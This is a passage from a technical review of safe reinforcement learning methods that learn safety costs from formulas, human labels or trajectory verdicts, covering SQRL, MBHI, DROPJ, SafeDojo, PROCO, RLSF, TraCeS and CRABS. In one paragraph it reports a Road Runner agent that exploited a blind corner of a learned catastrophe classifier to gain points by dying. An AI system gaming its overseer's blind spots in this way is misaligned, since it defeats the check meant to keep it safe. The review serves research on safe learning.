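The shortcut fails once a run can continue after a violation. CMBPO's simulated ant, for example, incurs a cost at every step it spends too close to a wall, and then runs on. If an observer reports only that 3 of 500 steps were unsafe, there are more than 20 million ways to place those three steps. A safety critic needs the right placement, because it passes risk back from particular states. (Other methods learn from verdicts on whole runs, but the five in the table have no way to use them.)

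Something also has to end the episode after a violation. A robot that falls over stops by itself, but one that scratches a table or frightens a bystander will carry on unless somebody notices. Labelling takes more work when violations don't end the episode and recognising them requires judgement.

### Verdicts on states that nobody has visited

Model-based methods need safety labels for imagined transitions as well as real ones. Safe MBPO draws 90% of each training batch from imagined data, so a batch of 256 transitions contains about 230 imagined ones. A person labelling one per second would need almost four minutes per update. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that the designers can write a function that classifies any state as safe or unsafe.

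CMBPO needs a function that returns the size of the cost. Its networks predict the next state and the reward, but Zanger and colleagues use known formulas to compute costs and determine when episodes end. A learned cost function would have added its own errors to those of the dynamics model.

Such a formula can be very short when the state is a list of positions and joint angles. A robot has fallen if its torso is below a certain height. But the formula can use only quantities that the model predicts. A real robot can detect a collision with a contact sensor, but an imagined robot has a sensor reading only if the model predicts one. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the ant's and humanoid's observations because they are difficult to model. That was harmless when the only violation was a fall, but it would have removed the safety signal from a task in which the robot must not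 press too hard.

Safety labelling is harder when the model predicts camera images, because there are no coordinates to put into a formula. A person or a program has to judge whether each image shows a safe state.

### Imitating a human overseer

In SQRL, a simulated robot hand trained for a million steps before starting its target task. A person who labelled one step per second would need about 278 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks, to label them all. If each episode lasted 500 steps and violations ended episodes, the person would need to label only the last step of each of the 2,000 episodes, which would take about 33 minutes.

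One way to reduce the labour is to have a person label some of the data and train a classifier to imitate them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over and blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

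An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier missed the danger in one corner of the screen. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level, and after 16 million frames it found that corner. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. A few wrong labels can evidently do a lot of harm when an agent gains from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

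Saunders and colleagues also estimate the human time $C$ that such a classifier requires:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the time per label, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations a person must look at to find one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives 4.4 hours. $\rho$ grows as the agent becomes safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ was about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, the estimated oversight time is a year or more.

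A player could avert every catastrophe in these games at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) wanted to prevent catastrophes that require earlier action, as with the car that can no longer stop. Their method, MBHI, combines the imitated overseer with a learned dynamics model.

The person only labels whether a state is dangerous, and four classifiers learn to imitate those labels. Before each action, the agent follows its current policy for $C$ steps in each of four learned dynamics models. In simplified notation, its risk estimate is

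$$p = \max_{1 \le c \le C}\; \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} B_i\big(\hat{s}^{\,j}_c\big)$$

where $B_i$ is the probability of catastrophe according to classifier $i$, and $\hat{s}^{\,j}_c$ is the state that model $j$ predicts after $c$ steps. If $p$ reaches a threshold, a planner replaces the action with one that leads away from the danger. The classifiers only have to recognise an obstacle, because the dynamics models work out whether the agent is about to hit it.

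In one test task, the agent has to look far enough ahead to stop a puck in time. The puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step and can change its speed by 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps and 0.16 units to stop. Ten imagined steps at full speed cover 0.25 units, which is enough for a timely warning. In another version of the task, the puck can stop within a single step, and the agent looks only one step ahead.

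Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. That version had the same classifiers and planner but no imagined rollouts, and it reliably prevented collisions only when the puck could stop at once. MBHI came close to zero collisions in both puck tasks and also did better with a robot arm and two ants. Looking further ahead than necessary brought little extra safety. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the rollouts, because MBHI also had a bonus for exploring safe regions and a penalty that grew near danger.

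The threshold is permissive. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.96 or 0.99 and apply it to the average of the dynamics models' predictions. If three models predict a certain crash and the fourth predicts a clear path, $p$ is only 0.75 and the agent goes ahead. The agent also takes its first 100,000 steps at random, before it has a trained dynamics model to check them with.

Labelling took about 0.1 seconds per state, and the phase lasted roughly three hours for the puck and arm tasks and five for the ants. To get enough unsafe examples, Xu and colleagues hid the collision penalty from the agent and sometimes started it next to the obstacle, so it probably kept colliding while the person watched. A collision also ended the episode in these tasks, so the simulator could have supplied the same labels without a person. The experiments therefore show that the imitation works, but they don't test whether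 people can label cases that no formula covers.

Recent work aims to automate more of the overseer's job than labelling. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most systems for learning with human intervention still rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the correction. Its intervention agent learns when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

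### Driving in a learned simulator

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) moves the human's work into the learned simulator. Its method, DROPJ, first trains a model on recorded video of a car racing game, without rewards or safety labels. A person then drives in the simulated video, deliberately making some mistakes. Afterwards, the person watches pairs of 20-step clips and judges whether each is safe. If both are safe, the person also chooses the better one.

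These answers train a reward model. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Training moves $P$ towards a target of 1 if only clip 1 is safe, or 0.75 if both clips are safe and the person prefers clip 1. $P$ reaches 0.75 when clip 1's total reward is about 1.1 higher than clip 2's. No finite difference brings $P$ to 1, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety judgements have a stronger influence on the model during training, but it doesn't rule out a planner going briefly onto the grass for enough extra reward.

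In the main experiment, driving onto the grass counted as unsafe. The person spent about five minutes driving and 66 minutes judging 500 pairs. Asking about safety as well as preference added less than a second per pair. Labelling each of the 20,000 steps of video in those pairs, at one second per step, would have taken five and a half hours. An earlier method, ReQueST, has the computer search for informative clips. It needed 102 minutes of labelling, and the person would have had to wait another four hours for the computer.

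The resulting agent slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on preferences alone, but it earned a lower return than the better of those agents. An agent that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in the game drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps during training. DROPJ had no violations in training because it never trained in the game, but its 600 recorded episodes had to include some unsafe driving. In the real world, someone would have to collect examples of such driving or find them in old logs.

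A second person judged the same clips. Among pairs they both answered, the two people disagreed on 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. The agent trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulated video contained glitches or the case was debatable.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the answers. The agent still stayed almost entirely on the road when they changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it was no longer safe when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The method therefore tolerates differing preferences between safe clips but depends heavily on correct safety judgements.

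A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. By changing the targets for each hazard, the researchers could make the agent avoid one more strictly, but it then usually avoided another less strictly. When the researchers gave collisions with cars less weight, the agent also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them. These results come from two labellers and ten test runs per agent in a video game, so they provide little evidence about hazards that are harder to see than grass.

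### Predicting contact in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the human judge with a small neural network. The method trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A learned video model predicts what the camera would show. The small network uses the robot's next eight movements and the video model's internal description of the scene to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.

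The policy then trains in imagined video under a cost limit enforced with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost of a run is the average over its 16 riskiest steps. If a 240-step run contains eight steps of certain contact and no other risk, the ordinary average is 0.03, but the average over the riskiest 16 is 0.5. The limit is 0.2, so the short collision counts as a violation, which it would not under the ordinary average.

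The contact predictor still needed labels, which came from a conventional simulator that detects contacts exactly. The training data included 750 runs with collisions and 750 without for each of four groups of tasks. For the real robot, the researchers added 50 demonstrations per task, none with collisions. This is a practical way to get labels if a simulator resembles the real task closely enough.

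With obstacles placed as in training, the robot using SafeDojo completed its task without contact in 53% of simulated episodes, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks. Averaged across tasks, 73% of episodes with SafeDojo and 71% with SafeVLA had no collision. When the obstacles were placed elsewhere, the robot completed its task without contact at almost the same rate with either method, just under 50%.

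The advantage was larger on real robots, where SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without contact and SafeVLA completed 18. This result is encouraging for a predictor trained without any real collisions, although each task had only ten trials. The labels are binary, like SQRL's, and don't record how hard the contact is.

### Writing the cost function from a description

Recordings of supervised robots often contain few or no violations, because people stop the robot before it hits anything. Xue, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) that the last state before such an intervention counts as safe in the data, even if a collision was already unavoidable. An algorithm trained on these recordings therefore gets no signal to avoid that state.

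The PROCO method uses a large language model to write a cost function from a written description of the state variables and the safety rule. The function should be stricter than the rule. For example, if the rule forbids touching a hazard, the function might also flag states just outside the hazard. The learned dynamics model then has to predict fewer steps between an irrecoverable state and the first flagged one, so its errors have less time to build up.

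PROCO checks the function against the data before using it. The function must flag every example in a set of at most 100 recorded violations, and the share of safe states it flags must fall within a chosen range. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again. If no candidate passes within the allowed attempts, PROCO uses the best one.

PROCO then uses the dynamics model to generate short rollouts from recorded states and keeps those that contain a predicted violation. It trains a critic on these rollouts to estimate the worst future violation, using the most pessimistic prediction in the ensemble. An existing offline algorithm can use this critic in place of its own.

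Xue and colleagues tested PROCO with three such algorithms on 17 simulated tasks, after removing every violation from the main training data. The table shows each algorithm's results without and with PROCO.

| Offline algorithm | Tasks with a safe policy | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

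The policies became much safer but earned much less reward, and on several tasks the safe policies earned almost none. The threshold for "safe" is also lenient. Costs are scaled down by a factor of 10 and a scaled cost of up to 1 counts as safe, so a safe policy can still spend up to ten steps per episode in unsafe states.

The policy's safety depends on the quality of the function the language model writes. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues left out the checks against data or stopped asking for a stricter rule, and one of the three language models they tried led to less safe policies than the other two. The language model also needs state variables with known meanings. Xue and colleagues leave to future work tasks with camera images, where formulas are hardest to write.

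## RLSF and TraCeS: per-step safety signals from whole-trajectory labels

A person can often tell whether a drive was acceptable even when nobody can write a rule for it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed or in bad weather. Giving the whole drive one label, called a trajectory label, takes much less work than labelling every step. But if someone rejects a run of 1,000 steps, the label alone doesn't show which step was at fault, a problem called credit assignment.

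When labels cover only whole trajectories, the only way to identify the unsafe steps is to compare trajectories. If rejected drives often contain a sharp swerve and accepted drives never do, the swerve is probably the reason for the rejections. RLSF and TraCeS both learn from such comparisons, and each produces a per-step cost that an ordinary constrained algorithm can use.

### RLSF: every step inherits the verdict

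*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator watches a run split into segments of equal length, which can be anything from a single step to the whole episode, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. RLSF assumes that the designers know the cost limit but not the cost function, and that every step is either safe or unsafe.

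A network estimates the probability $p(s,a)$ that a step is safe. The natural prediction for a segment is the product of these probabilities over its steps, but such products collapse on long segments. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the product over 1,000 steps is about $10^{-46}$. When Chirra and colleagues trained on the product directly, the gradients soon vanished or exploded. They therefore use a surrogate loss, which gives every step the label of its segment:

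$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one. The problem is now ordinary classification of single steps, with some wrong labels. All the wrong labels are of one kind. An unsafe step never occurs in a segment marked safe, so its label is always right, but a safe step gets the wrong label whenever something else in its segment was unsafe. If a step occurs $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the loss is lowest at

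$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if this falls below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an evaluator rejects 30 drives out of 100 because the car hit the kerb. Every drive begins with pulling away from the lights, so that step gets a 0.7 probability of being safe and a cost of 0. Hitting the kerb occurs only in rejected drives, so it gets a probability of 0 and a cost of 1. Both costs are correct. But if the evaluator rejects 60 drives, pulling away gets a probability of 0.4, and RLSF treats it and every other step that all the drives share as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. In this example, though, more drives from the same policy would not help, and only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove the errors.

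Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never lower than the original loss, so reducing it also limits the original. However, a network that classified every step perfectly would have an original loss of zero and an infinite surrogate loss, because the surrogate treats safe steps in unsafe segments as unsafe.

Since the errors only overestimate cost, a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost, provided the evaluator makes no mistakes and the feedback covers every state and action.

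Some of the overestimates are useful. Under whole-run labels, the state where the fast car can no longer stop occurs only in rejected runs, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1. RLSF can therefore identify irrecoverable states without a Bellman equation. But the same mechanism also marks harmless states that tend to accompany accidents.

### Asking only about unfamiliar runs

RLSF sends a run to the evaluator only if it contains enough new states. To decide which states are new, it multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so that similar states get the same code. A state counts as new if its code has not appeared in earlier feedback. RLSF therefore requests less feedback as the agent stops reaching new states.

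With a budget of about 2,000 runs, this rule worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. It depends only on states, so a dangerous action in a familiar state doesn't prompt a question. Chirra and colleagues tried counting new combinations of state and action instead, but performance got worse.

### How close RLSF comes to a known cost

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. Instead of a human evaluator, they used a script that had access to the true cost. They compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which also had access to the true cost. The table shows RLSF's average reward over six seeds and the reward from PPO-Lagrangian's best run.

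| Task | Steps per label | Runs labelled | Reward with RLSF | Reward with known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 (whole run) | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 (whole run) | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 |
| Hopper | 1,000 (whole run) | 1,925 | 1,409 | 1,705 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 (whole run) | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Car Push | 1 | 3,368 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

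On seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward achieved when the cost function is known. In the four tasks shown here with whole-run labels, the agent broke the constraint on at most 1.9% of steps. That rate is good for a speed limit or a boundary, but on Point Circle it still means about ten unsafe steps per run.

The last two rows are much weaker examples of learning from little feedback, because the evaluator had to label every step. Point Goal needed 7.9 million labels. At one per second, a person would need about 2,200 hours, or 55 working weeks. Chirra and colleagues used single steps there because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, and longer segments led to much more overestimation and much lower reward. They also used single steps in the driving scenarios, because an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have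 been labelled unsafe. RLSF could learn from whole-run labels when the unsafe behaviour was sustained, such as moving too fast, but not when it was a brief collision.

The learned cost also affects which data the agent collects next. If RLSF overestimates the cost of a region, the policy avoids it and never receives the feedback needed to correct the mistake. If RLSF underestimates the cost, the policy goes there and the evaluator corrects the estimate, but for a catastrophic state this happens only after the catastrophe. Chirra and colleagues saw policies become too cautious when they kept only a small store of past feedback, and they suspect this loop is partly responsible. Raising the cost limit by a constant recovered some reward on one task, but a constant larger than the true overestimate removes the safety guarantee, and nobody knows the overestimate in advance.

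The learned cost can work for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple point-shaped robot, using only its readings of obstacles and boundaries, and then trained a four-legged robot on it without new labels. On two tasks, the second robot earned 74% and 83% of the reward it earned with the true cost, with fewer violations. These results come from only three seeds.

### TraCeS: a product of per-step factors

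TraCeS (trajectory-based constraint estimation for safety) doesn't need to know the cost limit either. Low and colleagues assume that the labeller has a hidden measure of bad behaviour and rejects a run once the total exceeds a hidden tolerance. A label can cover a whole run or the part from the start up to a checkpoint. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the total exceeded the tolerance between steps 21 and 40.

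A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run forward from step to step, outputs a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1 at every step. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable:

$$P_t = f_0 \times f_1 \times \dots \times f_t$$

Suppose the factors for a three-step run are 0.99, 0.6 and 0.98. The predicted probability that the run is acceptable is then $0.99 \times 0.6 \times 0.98 = 0.58$, and the middle step accounts for most of the drop below 1. The step costs, $c_t = -\ln f_t$, are 0.01, 0.51 and 0.02, which sum to 0.54, or $-\ln 0.58$.

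Training compares each run's product with its label and adjusts all the factors together. Accepted runs push their factors towards 1. For a run of 1,000 steps to have a 90% predicted chance of being acceptable, the factors must average about 0.9999. A rejected run needs a low product, but the network can lower a factor without making its other predictions worse only at steps that accepted runs rarely contain, so training shifts the low factors towards those steps.

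RLSF avoids this kind of product. TraCeS adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and it doesn't let any logarithm fall below −7, so no factor can be smaller than about 0.0009. Checkpoint labels also supply shorter products to learn from. Lowering the floor to −10 made no consistent difference in tests on four tasks.

In RLSF a given state and action always have the same cost, whereas in TraCeS the cost also depends on what happened earlier in the run. This is necessary because the hidden rule in the main experiments allows 25 unsafe steps per run, so the 26th changes the label even if it looks exactly like the first. Later unsafe steps need not add any cost, since a run with 26 unsafe steps and a run with 500 are both labelled as rejected.

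### From a 90% target to a cost limit

Suppose the designers want at least 90% of runs to be acceptable. If $P$ is the predicted probability for a whole run, the target becomes $\mathbb{E}[P] \ge 0.9$. Standard constrained algorithms can't use this directly, because they limit an expected sum of step costs and $P$ is a product. Jensen's inequality provides the link. It implies that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

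$$\ln \mathbb{E}[P] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\ln P] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

If the expected total cost is at most $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.105, the right-hand side is at least $\ln 0.9$. The left-hand side is then also at least $\ln 0.9$, so $\mathbb{E}[P]$ is at least 0.9. The three-step run above has a total cost of 0.54, about five times the limit. TraCeS passes the step costs and this limit to PPO-Lagrangian, which treats them as an ordinary CMDP constraint.

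The resulting limit is stricter than the target. Suppose the network gives every acceptable run a probability of 0.99 and every unacceptable one 0.01. An unacceptable run then has a cost of 4.6, so the limit of 0.105 allows only about 2% of runs to be unacceptable, rather than 10%. A more confident network makes the limit stricter still. Low and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the two sides of the inequality, but acknowledge that it can be very loose on long runs.

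This extra caution doesn't help if the network mistakes bad runs for good ones. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier responds to predicted costs, so those runs won't raise the multiplier. Another limitation is that the inequality applies to an undiscounted sum of costs, while Low and colleagues use a discounted sum for continuing tasks. At their discount of 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its full value.

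### Twelve tasks with a hidden limit

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, in which robots had to run or circle without going too fast or leaving a safe area. Every task had a hidden limit of 25 unsafe steps per run. They compared TraCeS with constrained algorithms that were given the true cost and limit, with RLSF, which was given the limit, and with a simpler network that learned both a cost and a limit from the labels. The table shows average reward over eight seeds, with average cost in brackets.

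| Task | TraCeS | RLSF | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | Runs labelled, TraCeS | Runs labelled, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.2 (16.2) | 41.9 (1.6) | 46.6 (21.5) | 5,830 | 3,244 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.4 (11.3) | 14.3 (33.8) | 18.3 (23.5) | 4,005 | 7,479 |
| Ant | 2,885 (19.5) | 2,221 (5.8) | 3,313 (14.4) | 4,657 | 9,036 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,469 (0.5) | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,749 | 4,349 |
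| Hopper | 1,611 (17.1) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,046 (29.1) | 2,993 | 6,690 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 (24.1) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,682 (10.3) | 5,735 | 15,227 |

TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. The simpler network did so on five. Even with access to the true cost, PPO-Lagrangian did so on only seven, because its cost tends to oscillate around the limit. RLSF stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks its code supports.

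These averages don't show whether TraCeS met its target of 90% acceptable runs. If half the runs had 20 unsafe steps and the other half had 29, the average would be 24.5, but half the runs would be unacceptable. Several of TraCeS's averages are close enough to the limit of 25 that more than 10% of runs could have exceeded it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RLSF. Low and colleagues gave it the same labels, which turn unsafe only once the running total exceeds 25. RLSF's loss assumes that a single unsafe step makes a segment unsafe, but these labels mark unsafe steps before the limit as safe and harmless steps after it as unsafe. This may be why RLSF was so cautious on some tasks and went over the limit on another.

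### How many labels this takes

TraCeS received more feedback than the count of labelled runs suggests. On the longer tasks, each labelled run had a checkpoint every 20 steps, so a 1,000-step run supplied 50 labels, and training on Ant used about 233,000 in total. That total excludes labels from an existing dataset, which Low and colleagues used to train the network before the agent started learning. On four tasks without this pretraining, the agent still stayed within the limit but earned less reward.

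If violations can't be undone, a person can mark the moment of the violation and fill in every checkpoint from that, instead of answering 50 separate questions per run. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one researcher labelled 1,300 recorded robot runs this way in about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds each. At that speed, labelling Ant's 4,657 runs would take about nine hours. But a visible failure is easier to spot than a robot's 26th step above a speed limit.

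TraCeS reduces the labelling work by requesting labels for the runs whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, it still kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while the simpler network did so on two. Its reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter, however. When the 1,000 runs were chosen at random, the average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks.

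Results were worse with sparser labels. When Low and colleagues placed checkpoints every 100 steps instead of every 20, cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. With 5,000 labelled runs and a single label at the end of each, cost again exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, and HalfCheetah's average cost was 51. This second experiment is the fairest test of learning from one label per run, and its results are much less convincing than the main ones.

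Low and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random and describe TraCeS as robust to moderate noise. That is fair for three of the four tasks they tested, which stayed within the cost limit with 10% of labels wrong. Hopper was well over the limit with only 5% wrong, at an average cost of 34, and three of the four tasks were over it at 20%. Human mistakes may do more damage than random ones if they cluster around a particular situation, such as being in the corner of the Road Runner screen that Saunders and colleagues' classifier missed.

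### Where the blame falls

Because the simulator records the true cost, Low and colleagues could check whether TraCeS assigned cost to the right part of a run. They averaged the learned cost over five-step windows and compared each window with the average for the whole run. The learned cost was typically highest around when the total true cost crossed the limit, and below average on steps with no true cost.

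The checkpoints had already narrowed each violation down to 20 steps on Ant and Walker2d, and to five on the shorter tasks, so the network never had to find the cause among 1,000 steps. A run may also become unacceptable well after the mistake that caused the violation, as when a car brakes too late, so the agent still needs a critic to propagate the cost back to earlier steps.

In a small study, a simulated cheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps. A person labelled 100 runs for each of three seeds, and later judged ten test runs per seed without knowing which method produced them. The cheetah stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler network. This is some evidence that TraCeS can learn from a person's labels, but its lead over RLSF is only five runs, and the cheetah still fell in a third of the TraCeS runs. A fall is also easy to define with a formula,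 so the study doesn't test whether TraCeS can learn the vaguer judgements it is meant for.

### Violations that can be undone

TraCeS assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. This is true of a fall, a collision or a total that has passed its limit, but it can be false when the labeller is judging the final outcome. For example, if a cleaning robot moves a vase onto the floor, mops the table and puts the vase back, a labeller might reject the run at step 40 and accept it at step 60. The product of factors can never rise, so no set of factors can match both labels. TraCeS also assumes that the labeller's standards stay reasonably constant, but a real operator may become stricter over time.

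Even when these assumptions hold, the learned cost need not match the true one. Factors of 0.835 at all three steps would give the same product as 0.99, 0.6 and 0.98, and so the same loss on that run. Only other runs can show which version is right. If a robot always sounds a warning just before it swerves, the labels can't show whether the sound or the swerve is unsafe. Low and colleagues therefore present the learned cost as a useful substitute for control and don't claim to recover the hidden cost.

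Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured a similar ambiguity in values learned from comparisons between short clips. Their networks ranked whole runs reliably, but the overlap between the top 1% of steps varied from 39% to 92% across tasks and random seeds. They therefore use the values only to select whole runs, and train a policy to imitate those runs. With 200 yes-or-no labels, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. It could certify a selection on only four of 15 tasks, though the policies met the cost limit on 12. Using the values only to select whole runs may be sensible if recorded safe runs are plentiful, but it gives an agent no way to check its next action.

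### Training safety critics on learned costs

RLSF and TraCeS feed their costs to PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a critic to predict future cost and uses it to update the policy. This critic is a safety critic in a loose sense, but unlike the critics in SQRL and Recovery RL, it doesn't check actions before the agent takes them.

An earlier method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), comes closer. It also split the probability of a safe run into per-step factors, and trained a Q-function on their logarithms. This Q-function, too, only guided the policy's updates. The method used about 400,000 labelled runs per task, roughly a hundred times as many as TraCeS typically needed. On three tasks it did worse when the policy and critics did not receive the summary of earlier steps, which suggests that a critic for costs that depend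 on those steps needs the summary as an input.

TraCeS's factors could in principle replace the safety indicator in SQRL's Bellman equation. If $h$ is the summary of the run so far and $f$ is the factor for the current step, the equation without a discount becomes

$$Q(s,h,a) = (1-f) + f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s',h',a')\,\big]$$

Its value is the predicted probability that a still-acceptable run will become unacceptable. In the three-step example it is 0.42 at the start, 0.41 before the middle step and 0.02 before the last, so a threshold of 0.1 would block the first two steps if safer ones were available. Neither paper tests such a filter. RLSF's costs would be riskier here, because if RLSF wrongly marked one common state as unsafe, every action leading to it would look like a certain violation. The filter would then keep the agent away from that state, and the evaluator would never see a run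 that could correct the error.

Work on recorded data gives some evidence that spreading cost over earlier steps helps a critic. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) starts from runs that a monitor stopped at the first unsafe step. A recurrent network predicts after each step whether the run will end in a stop, and every rise in the prediction becomes that step's cost. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when a car pulls out, that step gets a cost of 0.5. The last step gets whatever cost brings the total to exactly 1.

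A critic trained on these costs showed risk rising gradually as the car approached traffic, while one trained on the stop label alone showed almost none until the end. Violations fell roughly fivefold in simulated driving and reaching tasks. But a stop label marks the first unsafe step, so it gives the critic more information than a label on the whole run would. Gelo and colleagues warn that the costs reflect statistical association, so they identify risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm.

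Other offline methods start from runs that people consider undesirable. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses these runs to learn which single steps are risky, and *OSIL* (2026) uses them to learn a cost. Both then train a policy to imitate recorded behaviour while avoiding the learned risks and costs.

### Judging imagined rollouts

Nobody appears to have used RLSF or TraCeS to judge imagined rollouts. Related methods, such as DROPJ and SafeDojo, judge them using other kinds of feedback. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trains a failure classifier on labelled recordings and uses it with a learned model of the environment.

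TraCeS would be harder to combine with a method like Safe MBPO, whose rollouts start from the middle of recorded episodes and last ten steps. The network needs a summary of the earlier steps to distinguish a first unsafe step from a 26th. Low and Kumar store this summary with each transition in the replay buffer, which would work if the network were fixed. But TraCeS keeps retraining its network, so the stored summaries would become outdated and need recomputing.

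Errors in the learned cost would also combine with errors in the dynamics model, a problem CMBPO avoids by using known cost formulas. The labels describe real runs, but the policy would train on imagined states that may be slightly inaccurate. It would drift towards any of these states that the dynamics model makes reachable and the cost network wrongly classifies as safe. New labels from real runs could expose these mistakes, but only after the agent has tried the behaviour in the real environment.

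With imagined rollouts, both methods would still need bad examples, because they learn what is unsafe from runs that someone has rejected. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS can produce unsafe runs early in training. They suggest collecting labels in simulation or from past failures, and these are the only acceptable sources if a violation would be catastrophic.

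## How the methods have fared as baselines

SQRL, Recovery RL, conservative safety critics (CSC) and Safe MBPO all did well in the papers that introduced them. When other researchers ran them as baselines, they usually had more violations than the newer method. Some of this gap reflects real weaknesses, but researchers who propose a new method also choose the tasks, the settings and the information that each rival receives.

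### CRABS: no violations on four balancing tasks

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set out to eliminate training violations altogether. Their method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns little reward. It then learns a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that marks out a region of states which the policy never leaves. The region contains every state with $h(s) \ge 0$, and it has to meet three conditions:

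- It contains the starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the region, every next state that the dynamics model considers possible is also in the region.

If the true next state is always among the possible ones, an agent that starts in the region stays there for ever. The region therefore can't contain irrecoverable states either. The form of the function takes care of the first two conditions:

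$$h(s) = 1 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{f(s) - f(s_0)}\big) - B(s)$$

Here $f$ is a neural network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a handwritten function that is close to 0 in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At $s_0$, $h$ is $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.31, and in unsafe states it is always negative. Training only has to enforce the remaining condition, by searching for the states where that condition fails worst and adjusting $f$ there.

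To explore, the agent samples 100 actions from a noisy version of its policy and takes one whose predicted next states all lie in the region. If there is none, it follows the certified policy. As it collects data, the predictions of its five dynamics networks become more similar and the region can grow.

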